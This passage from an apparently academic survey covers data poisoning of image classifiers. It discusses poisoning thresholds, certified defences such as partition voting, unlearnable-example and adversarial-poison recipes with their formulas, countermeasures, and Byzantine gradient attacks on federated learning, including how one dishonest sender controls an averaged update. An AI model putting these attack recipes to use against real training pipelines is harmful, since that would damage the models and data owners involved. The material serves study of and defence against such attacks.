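If inputs must stay between −1 and 1, the best poisoned point is at 1, where the gradient has length only 0.4975. The attacker then needs more poisoned points than clean ones, with a ratio of 0.5025/0.4975, or about 101%. The table shows the poison needed for this target and two others.

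| Target weight | Accuracy on clean points | Any input allowed | Inputs from −10 to 10 | Inputs from −1 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0% | 1.8% | 10.6% | 101% |
| 0.1 | 0% | 18.9% | 19.5% | 111% |
| 1 | 0% | 263% | 263% | 272% |

All three weights get every clean point wrong, but the poison needed ranges from 1.8% to 272%. The limits on inputs and the size of the margins matter as much as the target's accuracy. This fits the MNIST results, where clipping the poison to valid pixel values made it much weaker.

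An attacker who would accept any positive weight can do better than the table suggests. The trained weight is positive, and every clean point is misclassified, whenever ε times the poison's position exceeds 1. Any amount of poison therefore works if it is placed far enough out, such as 1% placed at 200. If inputs must lie between −1 and 1, the poison has to outnumber the clean data, so no minority attack on this dataset can make the model misclassify every clean point.

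### Testing the threshold

Lu and colleagues checked the theory using logistic regression on a toy dataset of 200 points in two dimensions. They chose many sets of target weights that misclassify every point and computed the threshold τ for each. Gradient Canceling lowered accuracy from 100% with clean training data to 0% if and only if the poisoning ratio was at or above the target's τ.

They also ran the attack below the threshold, on a dataset of three points where the target's threshold was about 67% poison and the attacker had 52%. Gradient Canceling failed to cancel the gradient at any learning rate they tried. They then divided the target weights by 1.1, which doesn't change any of the model's answers but lowers the threshold to about 51%. The attack then succeeded immediately with the same 52% poison, so the earlier failures were due to the target and not to a badly tuned search.

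The proved threshold falls as the number of classes rises. With ten classes, the constant is about 1.10 instead of 0.278, so the threshold is about four times smaller. Lu and colleagues used the two-class formula for their image experiments because it matched the results better. Their figure of 129% for the ResNet-18 target on CIFAR-10 is therefore an estimate. The proved minimum is roughly a third of the clean data, so 3% or 10% poison still cannot make those exact weights a resting point.

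On MNIST, Lu and colleagues fixed the poisoning ratio at 100% and tried targets they had overwritten more and more heavily. When a target's threshold exceeded 100%, the combined gradient stopped shrinking before it reached zero.

Targets near chance level therefore appear to require a lot of poisoned data. The convolutional network's main target, which would score about 74%, had an estimated threshold of 98%. Heavier overwriting tended to raise the threshold, so the version that scored 13% probably needs more than one poisoned image for every clean one. But the result applies only to those particular weights. Other weights can give equally bad answers with smaller margins. For example, halving the weights in the convolutional network's main target lowered its threshold from 98% to 42%.

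Poisoning can also do nearly as much harm without reaching the target weights. For logistic regression on MNIST, the proved threshold for reaching the main target is about 29% poison, but with only 10%, Gradient Canceling caused 90% of the accuracy loss that the target would have caused. "Unreachable" means that training cannot settle at exactly those weights, which does not rule out other harmful weights nearby.

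### What the theory leaves open for neural networks

For neural networks, crossing the threshold is necessary but not sufficient. The formula for τ covers only the last layer, whereas the gradients of every layer have to cancel. Even if they all do, training may end at a different point with zero gradient. Some of these points are also unstable, so the randomness of training would soon move the weights away from them. Lu and colleagues mention that their definition could require stability, but the basic version does not.

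The theory also applies to only one target set of weights at a time. Proving that 1% poison cannot make a network useless would require ruling out every set of weights with near-chance accuracy. A network with millions of weights has an enormous number of these, and Lu and colleagues acknowledge that checking a very ambitious set of targets may not be feasible.

Finally, the definition assumes that training settles. If poisoned gradients make the weights jump around or grow without limit, the definition does not apply, but the model may still be useless when training stops. A threshold above the attacker's budget therefore does not rule out this kind of failure.

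### Bounds for learners that remove outliers

The other approach is to choose a specific learner and prove a limit on the damage any attack can do to it. *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Steinhardt, Koh and Liang, 2017) does this for a learner that discards outliers and then trains a linear classifier with the hinge loss.

Their proof relies on the fact that training finds the model with the lowest total loss on the mixture of clean and poisoned data. The trained model's loss therefore can't exceed that of any comparison model θ. The most an attacker can do to θ is to put all the poison at whichever permitted point has the highest loss. This gives an upper bound:

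$$U(\theta) = L_{clean}(\theta) + \varepsilon \max_{(x,y)\in F} \ell(\theta; x, y)$$

L_clean is the average loss on the clean data, ℓ is the loss on one example, and F is the feasible set left after outlier removal. Losses are never negative, so the trained model's clean loss can't exceed U(θ). Steinhardt and colleagues lower this bound by alternating between finding the worst point for θ and adjusting θ to account for it. The points they collect also form a strong attack. If the loss this attack causes is close to the bound, there is little room for a better attack. The guarantee is approximate for new data because it uses the loss on clean training data in place of the test loss.

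Steinhardt and colleagues studied an outlier filter that removes points too far from the centre of their class. They tested the version most favourable to the defender, who is assumed to know the true centres. The data were the MNIST digits 1 and 7, and photographs of dogs and fish for which a neural network had already computed the features. With up to 30% poison, the bound on the average loss stayed below 0.1 on both datasets, and test error under their attack never exceeded 4%.

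The same defence did much worse on film reviews from IMDB. Adding only 3% poisoned data raised the error from 12% to 23%. The reviews contain nearly 90,000 different words, many of them irrelevant to whether a review is positive or negative, so an attacker has many ways to build a harmful review that stays close to the centre of its class.

A real defender has to estimate the centres from data that may include poison. With up to 5% poison, the digit classifier remained safe under this defence. With 30%, the attacker shifted the estimated centre of a class far enough to get harmful points past the filter. The error reached 37%, so the model had lost most of its value but was still better than chance.

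These bounds require a convex loss, so they apply to a linear classifier trained on fixed neural network features, but not to a deep network that also learns its features from the poisoned data.

### Splitting the data and taking a vote

Deep Partition Aggregation (DPA; Levine and Feizi, 2020), the voting defence that Lu and colleagues tried against Gradient Canceling, gives a guarantee that does work with deep networks. It splits the training images into k parts and trains a separate network on each, and the networks vote on the answer. The remainder after dividing the sum of an image's pixel values by k determines its part, so an attacker can't move clean images between parts by adding new ones.

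Since an added image can change only one vote, the vote count shows how much poison an answer can withstand. Suppose 1,200 networks vote on a picture of a 1, with 800 votes for "1" and 300 for "7". In the worst case, each poisoned image turns a vote for "1" into a vote for "7" and narrows the lead of 500 by two. The answer is safe against any 250 additions or removals. (At exactly 250 the classes tie, and DPA breaks ties in favour of the lower class number.) In general, with n_1 votes for the winner and n_2 for the runner-up, the guarantee covers about

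$$\frac{n_1-n_2}{2}$$

changes, and never more than k/2. Replacing an image counts as two changes, one removal and one addition.

This proof holds for any attack method and for added images with any pixels and any label. It covers each test image separately, but it also limits availability attacks. If half of the test images are correctly classified and safe against a given number of changes, accuracy can't fall below 50% under any attack of that size. The real minimum may be higher, because the proof allows different poison for each test image, whereas an actual attacker has to use one poisoned dataset for all of them.

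The table shows how much poison this 50% guarantee covers. It includes a version of DPA that defends against attackers who can change only labels. In this version, every network can also learn from all the images with their labels removed.

| Dataset and number of networks | Attacker may | Changes covered | Relative to training set size | Accuracy without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1,200 | Add or remove images | 448 | 0.75% | 95.9% |
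| MNIST, 3,000 | Add or remove images | 509 | 0.85% | 93.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 50 | Add or remove images | 9 | 0.018% | 70.2% |
| CIFAR-10, 250 | Add or remove images | 5 | 0.010% | 55.7% |
| MNIST, 3,000 | Change labels | 645 | 1.1% | 93.9% |
| CIFAR-10, 1,000 | Change labels | 392 | 0.78% | 89.0% |

Using more networks gives the attacker more votes to change, but each network learns from fewer images. This works on MNIST because the task is easy. With 3,000 networks, each one trains on about 20 digits and is right only half the time, yet the vote is right 93% of the time. On CIFAR-10, each network needs more images. For DPA's guarantee to cover 500 added images, 1% of that dataset, it would need at least 1,000 networks. With that many, accuracy is only 44.5% before any attack.

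DPA can lower accuracy more than known attacks do. With 50 networks and no poison, it scores 70% on CIFAR-10. The single ResNet-18 that Lu and colleagues attacked still scored 77% when half of its training data was poison. The comparison is rough because the two experiments used different network designs, but few developers would give up that much accuracy to prevent a smaller loss.

Lu and colleagues made a more direct comparison by testing Gradient Canceling against DPA with 1,200 voting models on MNIST at ε = 0.8%.

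| Model type | One model, clean | One model, poisoned | DPA, clean | Points DPA lost to the poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 92.4% | 84.1% | 91.3% | 4.7 |
| Fully connected network | 98.0% | 95.8% | 94.7% | 1.3 |
| Convolutional network | 99.1% | 96.4% | 95.5% | 1.7 |

DPA reduced the damage from poison for all three models. For logistic regression, it was worth using because it raised accuracy after the attack from roughly 84% to 87%. But for both neural networks, a single model trained on poisoned data was more accurate than DPA trained on clean data. The argument for DPA is that it also covers stronger attacks that nobody has found yet.

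### Is there room for better guarantees?

Later researchers have tried to get more protection from the same data. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) introduced Finite Aggregation, which uses each example to train several of the voting models according to a fixed plan. Each model gets more data, but a poisoned example can affect more votes.

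*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022), by the same researchers, conjectures that if a learner needs at least n clean examples to get a test case right, the number of poisoned examples that any defence can tolerate in a training set of N is at most proportional to N/n. This would explain why MNIST, which takes few examples to learn, allows much larger guarantees than CIFAR-10. If the conjecture is true, DPA and Finite Aggregation are already within a constant factor of the best possible defence, provided they use the most data-efficient learner. The conjecture applies to each test case separately, so an attacker who can change any one answer might still be unable to change most of them at once.

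### Certificates from 2025 and 2026

DPA assumes that a single poisoned example can always change a network's vote, which is often too pessimistic. In *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026) instead calculate how many changed labels each network can withstand. On CIFAR-10, the median guarantee was 219 changed labels with 10 networks, compared with 173 with 1,000 networks of the same kind. Levine and Feizi had reported a higher median, 392, using a different classifier. The main advance is therefore that strong guarantees may not need hundreds of networks.

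Mohgaonkar and colleagues also certified a single model trained on all of CIFAR-10. Some of its correct answers were safe against up to 1,000 changed labels, or 2% of the data. However, their calculation is exact only for infinitely wide networks, whose behaviour follows a simpler formula, and approximate for real ones. It also assumes the attacker can't change the images.

Another approach limits how much each example can affect training. In differentially private SGD, the learner shortens any gradient above a set length and adds random noise at every step, so a small amount of poison only slightly changes the probabilities of the possible trained models. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) uses this to derive guarantees against added and removed examples. Its CIFAR-10 experiments compare this approach with DPA using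 100 networks, which can cover at most 50 changes, or 0.1% of the dataset. The differentially private method requires training many models to estimate how often they predict each answer, and the noise can lower accuracy.

Some new certificates cover more kinds of attack, though not necessarily larger amounts of poison. Rose and Oprea (2026), in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, train on random samples of the data with added noise. Their guarantees cover an attacker who alters a limited number of examples by a limited amount, but not one who adds new examples. Gosch, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning*, extend DPA to networks that learn from graphs, where an attacker might add false links between items.

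All the voting and noise methods change how the model learns. A guarantee for ordinary training is harder because the proof has to track the weights through every step. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) does this by computing, for each weight, a range that contains every value the attacker could give it. The guarantee is valid, but the ranges can widen at each step until they include almost any model, which makes it worthless.

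*Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, 2026) avoids that widening by writing the whole training run, the attacker's choices and the final test as one optimisation problem. Solving it finds the worst possible attack and proves that no other attack does more damage. The attacker is assumed to know the weights at every step and may try to stop training from converging, a case that reachability doesn't cover. However, the computation needed rises so steeply that the paper gives exact results only for small linear models, with a fixed starting point and data order.

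A search for certificates from 2025 and 2026 found none that guarantees useful accuracy for an ordinarily trained deep network on CIFAR-10 with 1% arbitrary added data. DPA guarantees 50% accuracy on that dataset only up to 0.018% added data, less than a hundredth of the smallest amount Lu and colleagues used to test Gradient Canceling there. Between those two amounts, no one has proved that the model stays useful or demonstrated a one-time attack that makes it useless.

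## Experiments that alter the whole training set

In 2021, two research groups made image classifiers useless by changing the training pictures so slightly that people would hardly notice. ResNet-18 normally reaches about 95% accuracy on CIFAR-10, but its accuracy fell to 20% or less in one group's experiments and to about 6% in the other's. Gradient Canceling left the same type of network at 77%, even at ε = 100%.

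These attackers acted only once, before training. They kept every label correct and did not need the victim's weights, but they altered every training image, so the learner had no clean data to counteract the poison. The results are very different when the learner has even a few clean images.

Most of these researchers present the technique as protection for data owners. The owner alters photos before posting them online, so that a company that scrapes them can't use them to train a good model. The owner is therefore the attacker, and the company is the victim. One party rarely controls a whole dataset, but *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons* (Fowl, Chiang and colleagues, 2021) suggests that a social media company could alter all its users' photos before publishing them. The photos must still look normal, so most of these studies change each colour value, which runs from 0 to 255,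 by at most 8.

### Error-minimising noise

Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Unlearnable Examples*, added noise that lowers the training loss. They solve

$$\min_{\theta}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\; \min_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty \le r}\; L\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Here x_i is an image, y_i its label, δ_i the noise and r the largest change allowed to any colour value. The weights θ belong to a source model, which the attacker trains only to make the noise. In the two-level problem that other one-time attackers face, the victim lowers a loss and the attacker raises one. Here both levels lower the same loss, which makes the problem much easier:

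1. Train the source model on the noisy images for ten steps.
2. Adjust the noise on each image in 20 small steps that lower the loss.
3. Repeat until the source model classifies 99% of the noisy images correctly.

Each small adjustment in step 2 is

$$x' \leftarrow \Pi_r\big(x' - s\cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(f_\theta(x'),y))\big)$$

where s is a tenth of r and Π_r cuts back any change that exceeds r.

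An example with almost no loss also has almost no gradient, so it barely changes the weights. The victim's training loss soon gets close to zero, although the network has learned hardly anything about dogs or ships. Gradient Canceling, by contrast, needs poisoned images with very large gradients.

Huang and colleagues reduced ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 19.9% by adding a separate noise pattern to each image, and to 16.4% by adding one pattern per class. On 100 classes from ImageNet, one pattern per class reduced accuracy from 77% to 2.7%, where guessing would score 1%. They made the noise using a ResNet-18, but it also worked on other networks. The attacker doesn't need data like the victim's to make the patterns. When Huang and colleagues made one pattern per class from ImageNet pictures and added them to CIFAR-10, three networks ended at around 10% accuracy.

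### Adversarial examples as training data

An adversarial example is an image with a small change that makes a trained model misclassify it. Attackers normally use them against a finished model, but Fowl and colleagues trained models on them.

They first trained a "crafting" model on clean data and froze its weights, θ*. Then they changed the training images to raise that model's loss:

$$\max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty \le r}\; \sum_i L\big(F(x_i+\delta_i;\,\theta^*),\, y_i\big)$$

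In a class-targeted version, they instead pushed each image towards a particular wrong class:

$$\min_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty \le r}\; \sum_i L\big(F(x_i+\delta_i;\,\theta^*),\, g(y_i)\big)$$

The function g pairs every class with a different one, such as dog with cat. The images keep their original labels in both versions. Because θ* never changes, the attacker doesn't have to retrain a model while making the noise.

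Huang and colleagues had also tried error-raising noise, using 20 adjustment steps per image, and found that networks still learned when each image had its own pattern. Fowl and colleagues used 250 steps. In *Poisons that are learned faster are more effective*, Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2022) later varied the number of steps for the class-targeted version. ResNet-18's final accuracy was 62% with 10 steps, 12% with 100 and 8% with 250.

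In the original experiments, the untargeted version reduced ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 6.25%, and that of four other networks to between 6% and 11%. When colour values could change by at most 4, ResNet-18's accuracy was 40% with the untargeted version and 24% with class targeting. On the full ImageNet, the untargeted version lowered accuracy from 67% to 37%, and class targeting lowered it to 1.45%, which is above the 0.1% expected from guessing among 1,000 classes but too low for the model to be usable.

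A score below 10% on CIFAR-10, which is chance level, means that the network makes systematic errors. Fowl and colleagues found that ResNet-18 correctly classified 99.99% of the altered training images but only 6.16% of the same images before alteration. They argue that a dog picture pushed towards "cat" contains features that networks use to recognise cats. Because the picture is still labelled "dog", the network learns to link those features with dogs, and then labels clean cats as dogs. To test this, they gave the altered images the labels that the crafting model assigned to them, and accuracy rose from 6.25% to 75.69%.

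A network that makes such regular mistakes is useless to anyone who trusts its answers, but the answers still carry information. With class targeting, someone who knew g could recover the correct class from many of them. A network that scores below chance has therefore not failed more completely than one that scores at chance.

### Why the noise works: shortcuts

In *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) found that the successful attacks have a common feature. Their noise is linearly separable, meaning that a simple linear model can work out an image's class from the noise alone. This gives the network a shortcut, because the noise is easier to learn than features such as a dog's shape. The network learns the noise first, and the loss then falls so low that further training does little to teach it shapes. The shortcut fails on clean test images because they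 don't contain the noise.

To test this idea, Yu and colleagues generated artificial linearly separable noise without attacking any model. This noise was enough for a successful attack, and their method ran about ten times faster than earlier ones.

Poisoning can work without linear separability, though. In *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Current Status of Neural Tangent Generalization Attacks*, Hapuarachchi and Xiong (2026) trained a linear classifier on CIFAR-10 images. It fitted 48% of the labels on clean images, nearly 100% with error-minimising noise, and only 49% with autoregressive noise, where the noise at each pixel depends on the noise at nearby pixels. Yet autoregressive noise reduces ResNet-18's accuracy to about 11%. This noise may still be a shortcut that a convolutional network can use but a linear model can't.

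The linear classifier is also a quick test for tampering. If such a simple model fits nearly all the labels in a set of natural photographs, someone has probably altered the photographs. The test would not detect autoregressive noise.

### What happens when some images stay clean

A shortcut doesn't help the network fit images without the noise, so if some training images are clean, their loss stays high until the network learns what the objects look like. Both 2021 papers tested this by altering only part of CIFAR-10 and training ResNet-18 on the mixture. They also trained a separate ResNet-18 on the clean part alone, which shows what the altered images contributed. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

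| Share of images altered | Error-minimising noise: mixture | Clean part alone | Adversarial examples: mixture | Clean part alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 94.4 | 93.8 | 93.7 | 93.9 |
| 40% | 93.1 | 92.6 | – | – |
| 50% | – | – | 92.2 | 92.5 |
| 60% | 91.9 | 89.8 | – | – |
| 80% | 86.9 | 84.3 | 88.2 | 87.9 |
| 90% | – | – | 85.3 | 82.3 |
| 100% | 19.9 | – | 6.3 | – |

When the altered images are adversarial examples, including 5,000 clean images alongside 45,000 altered ones raises accuracy from 6% to 85%. At most of the proportions tested, training on the mixture gives slightly higher accuracy than training on the clean images alone. In the two papers' comparisons, adding the altered images lowers accuracy by at most 1.6 percentage points, on ImageNet with half of the images altered.

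Accuracy still falls as the altered share grows, but mainly because the learner has fewer clean images. Altering an image has roughly the same effect as deleting it. This helps an owner who wants to keep photos out of someone else's model, but not an attacker who wants to break the model. Adding altered images to a full clean dataset would probably do almost nothing, since the learner would still have all the clean images.

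Newer attacks show the same pattern. Huang, Styborski and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging Imperfect Restoration for Data Availability Attack*, repeated the test with eight attacks, including their own. Accuracy ranged from 10% to 33% when every image was altered. When 80% were altered, it ranged from 86% to 88%, compared with 77% for a network trained only on the clean images.

The attacker can do better by choosing which images to alter. When Huang, Ma and colleagues altered every bird picture in CIFAR-10 and nothing else, ResNet-18 failed to recognise most clean birds but still recognised the other nine classes. In a face recognition experiment, they altered the photos of 50 people out of 10,575. Accuracy was 16% for those 50 and 86% for everyone else. Fowl and colleagues reduced accuracy to 8% for the people whose photos were altered. Fewer than 1% of the identities were affected, but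 the network was trained on no clean photos of those people.

Huang, Ma and colleagues also tested face verification, which compares the features of two photos to decide whether they show the same person. Verification still worked well for the 50 protected people, because the network had learned from everyone else's photos how to compare faces.

### Parameter Matching: an attack for partial control

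In *Beyond Full Poisoning*, Zhe and Sakuma (2025) designed an attack for an owner who controls only part of the training data. They argue that earlier methods have conflicting goals, because the simulated victim lowers its loss on clean images while the attacker tries to raise the loss on clean images of the same kind.

Their Parameter Matching Attack aims for a particular bad model instead, much as Gradient Canceling does. The attacker trains this "destination" model on clean images mixed with images that have random wrong labels. At the same time, the attacker trains a second model on the same clean images mixed with altered images that have correct labels. After each training step, the attacker adjusts the altered images to reduce

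$$d = \frac{\|\theta^{des}_{t+1}-\theta_{t+1}\|^2}{\|\theta^{des}_{t+1}-\theta^{des}_{t}\|^2}$$

The numerator is the squared distance between the two models' weights after the step. The denominator is the squared length of the destination model's step. Dividing by it keeps the measure useful late in training, when steps become short. If the attack works, correctly labelled images move a network in nearly the same way as wrongly labelled ones would. The attacker does not know the victim's clean images and uses others from the same distribution.

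The table shows ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10, starting from 94.2% with clean data.

| Largest change to a colour value | 20% altered | 40% | 60% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 93.5 | 92.3 | 91.3 | 90.9 |
| 16 | 92.7 | 91.1 | 83.9 | 78.0 |
| 25 | 88.4 | 72.0 | 64.1 | 60.2 |

At the usual limit of 8, the attack does almost nothing. It needs changes of up to 25, about a tenth of the full range. Stronger noise alone does not explain the damage, because seven rival attacks in the same comparison left at least 91.9% accuracy with 40% altered. (Six of them had the same limit of 25, while the seventh uses filters and has no direct limit.)

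Unlike those in the 2021 experiments, these altered images make the model less accurate than if they had been left out. With 40% of the images altered, a model trained on only the clean 60% should score about 92%, judging from the clean-only results of Huang, Ma and colleagues, but a model trained on all the images scores 72%. That is still 62 percentage points above random guessing, compared with 84 without poisoning. The attacker also controls two images for every three clean ones, a poisoning ratio of 67%.

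When the attacker knew the victim's exact clean images, accuracy at this share fell by only another half a point, so the attacker's lack of knowledge does little to limit the attack. Zhe and Sakuma also describe an effective countermeasure for learners who collect data from several sources. The learner trains a separate model on each source and tests it on clean images. A model trained only on altered images does very badly, so the test identified the poisoned source every time. It would not work so easily if the attacker spread the altered images over many sources.

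### Countermeasures

**Early stopping.** A network may learn useful features before it learns the shortcuts. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on 25 kinds of altered data for 100 epochs and recorded its best and final accuracy. With adversarial examples, accuracy peaked at 57% and ended at 8%. Stopping at the eighth epoch would have produced a poor model, but not a useless one. Error-minimising noise with a separate pattern for each image held accuracy to 34% at its peak and 33% at the end.

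In general, noise that networks fitted faster left a lower peak accuracy. The lowest peak was 24.5%, from a simple pattern that divided each picture into four regions and tinted them according to the class. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues recommend judging attacks by the peak. This is sensible, but the learner needs clean held-out images to find the peak. If the held-out images came from the same altered source, accuracy on them would keep rising while accuracy on clean images fell.

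**Augmentation.** People training image networks often crop, flip or blend the images so that the network doesn't rely on accidental details. Standard cropping and flipping did not stop error-minimising noise. Mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels, raised accuracy from 20% to 59% when each image had its own noise pattern, but only from 16% to 18% when each class shared one pattern. Fowl and colleagues tested augmentation against class-targeted adversarial examples and got 16% accuracy with Mixup and 12% with blurring.

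Strong JPEG compression discards fine detail, including most of the poisoning noise. *Transferable Availability Poisoning Attacks* (Liu, Backes and Zhang, 2023) reports that it restored accuracy to 81% against error-minimising noise and 85% against adversarial examples. Clean images compressed in the same way also gave 85%. Removing the colour raised accuracy to 91% against error-minimising noise but left it at 10% against adversarial examples.

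**Adversarial training.** At every step, the learner changes each training image slightly to raise the loss, then trains on the changed image. This makes the network less sensitive to small changes, so it can't rely on faint noise. Fowl and colleagues recovered 83% accuracy this way. However, adversarial training takes much more computation and lowers accuracy even when the training data is clean. They cite a ResNet-50 on ImageNet whose accuracy fell from 76% to 48% on clean data.

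Attackers adapted. Fu, He and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Unlearnable Examples*, included the learner's changes, η, in the calculation of the noise:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_i\; \min_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty\le r}\; \max_{\|\eta_i\|_\infty\le \rho}\; L\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta_i+\eta_i),\,y_i\big)$$

The noise now has to keep the loss low even after the learner makes the worst change ρ allows. This noise largely defeats adversarial training, but not compression.

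In contrastive learning, a network first learns, without labels, to give similar features to two altered views of the same picture. A linear classifier then learns to predict the labels from those features. Noise that predicts the label is much less useful to the network in the first stage. Liu and colleagues found that networks trained on data with error-minimising noise reached 18% accuracy with ordinary training but around 89% with contrastive learning.

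Liu and colleagues' Transferable Poisoning alternates between lowering an ordinary training loss and a contrastive one, with a network shared by both tasks. Across six learning methods, the highest accuracy after training on altered CIFAR-10 was 42%, compared with 49% for the strongest earlier attack. Ordinary training reached 37%, so the attacker accepts less damage there in exchange for affecting more learning methods. Accuracy rose sharply as soon as Liu and colleagues left some images unaltered.

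Starting from a pre-trained network may also help the learner. Hapuarachchi and Xiong started from a pre-trained ResNet-50 and trained it on altered CIFAR-10 images. It reached 77% accuracy with adversarial examples and 31% with error-minimising noise. Their setup differs from the original ones in other ways, so pre-training may not explain the whole gain.

Hapuarachchi and Xiong's review focuses on the neural tangent generalization attack, which uses the theory of infinitely wide networks to predict how a trained network will respond to the noise, so the attacker doesn't need to know the victim's network. Defenses have undone most of the damage. Hapuarachchi and Xiong used adversarial training to raise accuracy to 83%, compared with about 85% from training on clean data. They also cite other researchers who estimated the linear patterns in the images and removed them, which raised ResNet-18's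 accuracy from 41% to 82%.

### Imperfect restoration

One attack that withstands these countermeasures much better uses filters instead of faint added noise. An earlier method, CUDA, blurs all the images in a class with the same random filter, so that the type of blur reveals the class. This is harder to remove but makes the pictures visibly worse. Huang, Styborski and colleagues add a second filter for each class, fitted by least squares to undo the blur as well as possible:

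$$x' = x \star R_c \star A_c$$

Here R_c is the blurring filter for class c, A_c is the restoring filter, and ⋆ means applying a filter across the image. The restoring filter makes the blurred image look sharper but leaves traces that differ between classes.

The table shows ResNet-18's accuracy on fully altered CIFAR-10 in their experiments. Compression here means removing the colour and then applying JPEG.

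| Training data | Ordinary training | Mixup | Compression | Adversarial training | Contrastive learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 93.9 | 95.5 | 82.4 | 89.6 | 90.6 |
| Error-minimising noise | 32.5 | 54.2 | 82.1 | 89.3 | 88.5 |
| Robust error-minimising noise | 18.9 | 23.3 | 80.0 | 34.5 | 86.7 |
| Adversarial examples | 12.5 | 33.3 | 81.1 | 85.7 | 75.8 |
| CUDA | 21.9 | 21.8 | 21.9 | 48.6 | 66.6 |
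| Imperfect restoration | 10.4 | 16.0 | 29.4 | 32.2 | 43.2 |

For each of the three noise attacks, at least one countermeasure restores accuracy to 80% or more, but imperfect restoration keeps accuracy at or below 43% in every column. These countermeasures are general, however, and a learner who knew about the filters could try to estimate those filters and reverse them. Clean data is still the simplest remedy. When 20% of the images are clean, accuracy under this attack rises from 10% to 86%.

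### An attacker with a minority of the images

Attacks on the whole training set show that neural networks have no general immunity to small changes made to images before training, even when the labels are correct. An attacker who alters only a minority of the images fails because the network learns from the clean images what it cannot learn from the altered ones.

Altering whole classes partly avoids this. In another experiment, Huang, Ma and colleagues altered all the pictures of airplanes, cars, ships and trucks, which make up 40% of CIFAR-10. The network failed on those four classes and recognised the other six as usual. If it got none of the four right and 95% of the rest, its overall accuracy would be 57%, well below the 72% that remained when Parameter Matching altered the same share of pictures, chosen at random. But removing the four classes from the dataset would do about as much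 damage, and the learner could repair that damage by finding clean pictures of them. To reduce accuracy to chance level this way, the attacker would have to alter nearly every class.

Bouaziz and colleagues list "the first data poisoning availability attack on neural networks" among their contributions. Taken literally, that is wrong, because Fowl and colleagues had already pushed networks' accuracy below chance in 2021. In their abstract, Bouaziz and colleagues claim more narrowly that they were the first to do this with a minority of poisoned points, which is consistent with all the results here.

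## Attacks that send false gradients, and when data can imitate them

In federated learning and other kinds of shared training, a server sends the current weights to many machines each round and combines the gradients they return into one update. An attacker who controls one of these machines can make it return a false gradient instead of one computed from data. Researchers call a machine that may return anything "Byzantine", a term from distributed computing.

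### How one sender controls an average

Servers usually average the gradients. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved that a single dishonest sender among n can then choose the update. Suppose this sender wants the update u, and the others send g_1 to g_{n−1}. The dishonest sender submits

$$g_n = n\,u - \sum_{i=1}^{n-1} g_i$$

and the average becomes

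$$\frac{1}{n}\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{n-1} g_i + n\,u - \sum_{i=1}^{n-1} g_i\Big) = u$$

The same trick works for any weighted sum that gives the dishonest sender a weight other than zero.

With plain SGD, the attacker can choose u = (θ_t − θ_bad)/η, which makes the next weights exactly θ_bad. One message is therefore enough to install any weights, including weights that leave the model at chance level. Researchers judge data poisoning against this standard of total failure.

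A lone attacker needs a very large gradient, which is hard to produce with a real image but easy to send directly. For example, to reverse an update from 99 honest machines whose gradients average h, the attacker sends −199h. Exact control also requires knowing what everyone else sent, which Blanchard and colleagues assume. An attacker who only wants to wreck the model doesn't need to know this, because a large enough random vector dominates the average.

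### Krum and Multi-Krum

A server can defend itself by ignoring gradients that are far from the rest, but whether this works depends on how it measures distance. Suppose it picks the gradient with the smallest total squared distance to all the others, which is always the one closest to the average. Two attackers can beat this rule by working together. For example, if each gradient is a single number, seven honest senders might report values near 0 while one attacker sends 800 and the other sends 100. The average of all nine is then about 100, so the server picks the second attacker's value.

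Blanchard and colleagues fixed this with an aggregator called Krum, which compares each gradient only with its nearest neighbours. If the server expects at most f dishonest senders among n, the score of gradient i is

$$s(i) = \sum_{j \in N_i} \|g_i - g_j\|^2$$

where N_i contains the n − f − 2 gradients closest to g_i. Krum uses the gradient with the lowest score as the update. The far-away accomplice no longer helps, because it isn't among anyone's nearest neighbours. A dishonest gradient has at most f − 1 accomplices, so at least n − 2f − 1 of its neighbours are honest, and it can only get a low score by staying close to them.

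Krum throws away all but one gradient, which wastes most of the honest machines' work. Multi-Krum instead averages the m gradients with the lowest scores, often with m = n − f. *Byzantine Machine Learning* (Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues, 2026) reports that practitioners clearly prefer Multi-Krum, and that several comparisons show it is more robust and makes training faster.

Bareilles and colleagues measure an aggregator's weakness by its worst possible error, relative to how much the honest gradients differ among themselves:

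$$\kappa^* = \sup \frac{\|F(g_1,\dots,g_n)-\bar g\|^2}{\frac{1}{n-f}\sum_{i\ \text{honest}} \|g_i-\bar g\|^2}$$

Here F is the aggregator's output and ḡ is the average of the n − f honest gradients. For a plain average, κ* is infinite. With 100 senders, 20 of them dishonest, their formulas give a κ* between 1.3 and 4.4 for Multi-Krum with m = 80, and between 1.6 and 7.8 for Krum, while no aggregator can have a κ* below 0.33. They present this as the first proof that Multi-Krum is robust, although *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) had already bounded the error of a slightly adapted version.

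These bounds are relative to the honest gradients' spread, which is a weakness. Small differences between the gradients add up over a network's millions of weights, so the total spread can be much larger than the average gradient. An aggregator can then satisfy its bound and still move the model the wrong way.

### A Little Is Enough

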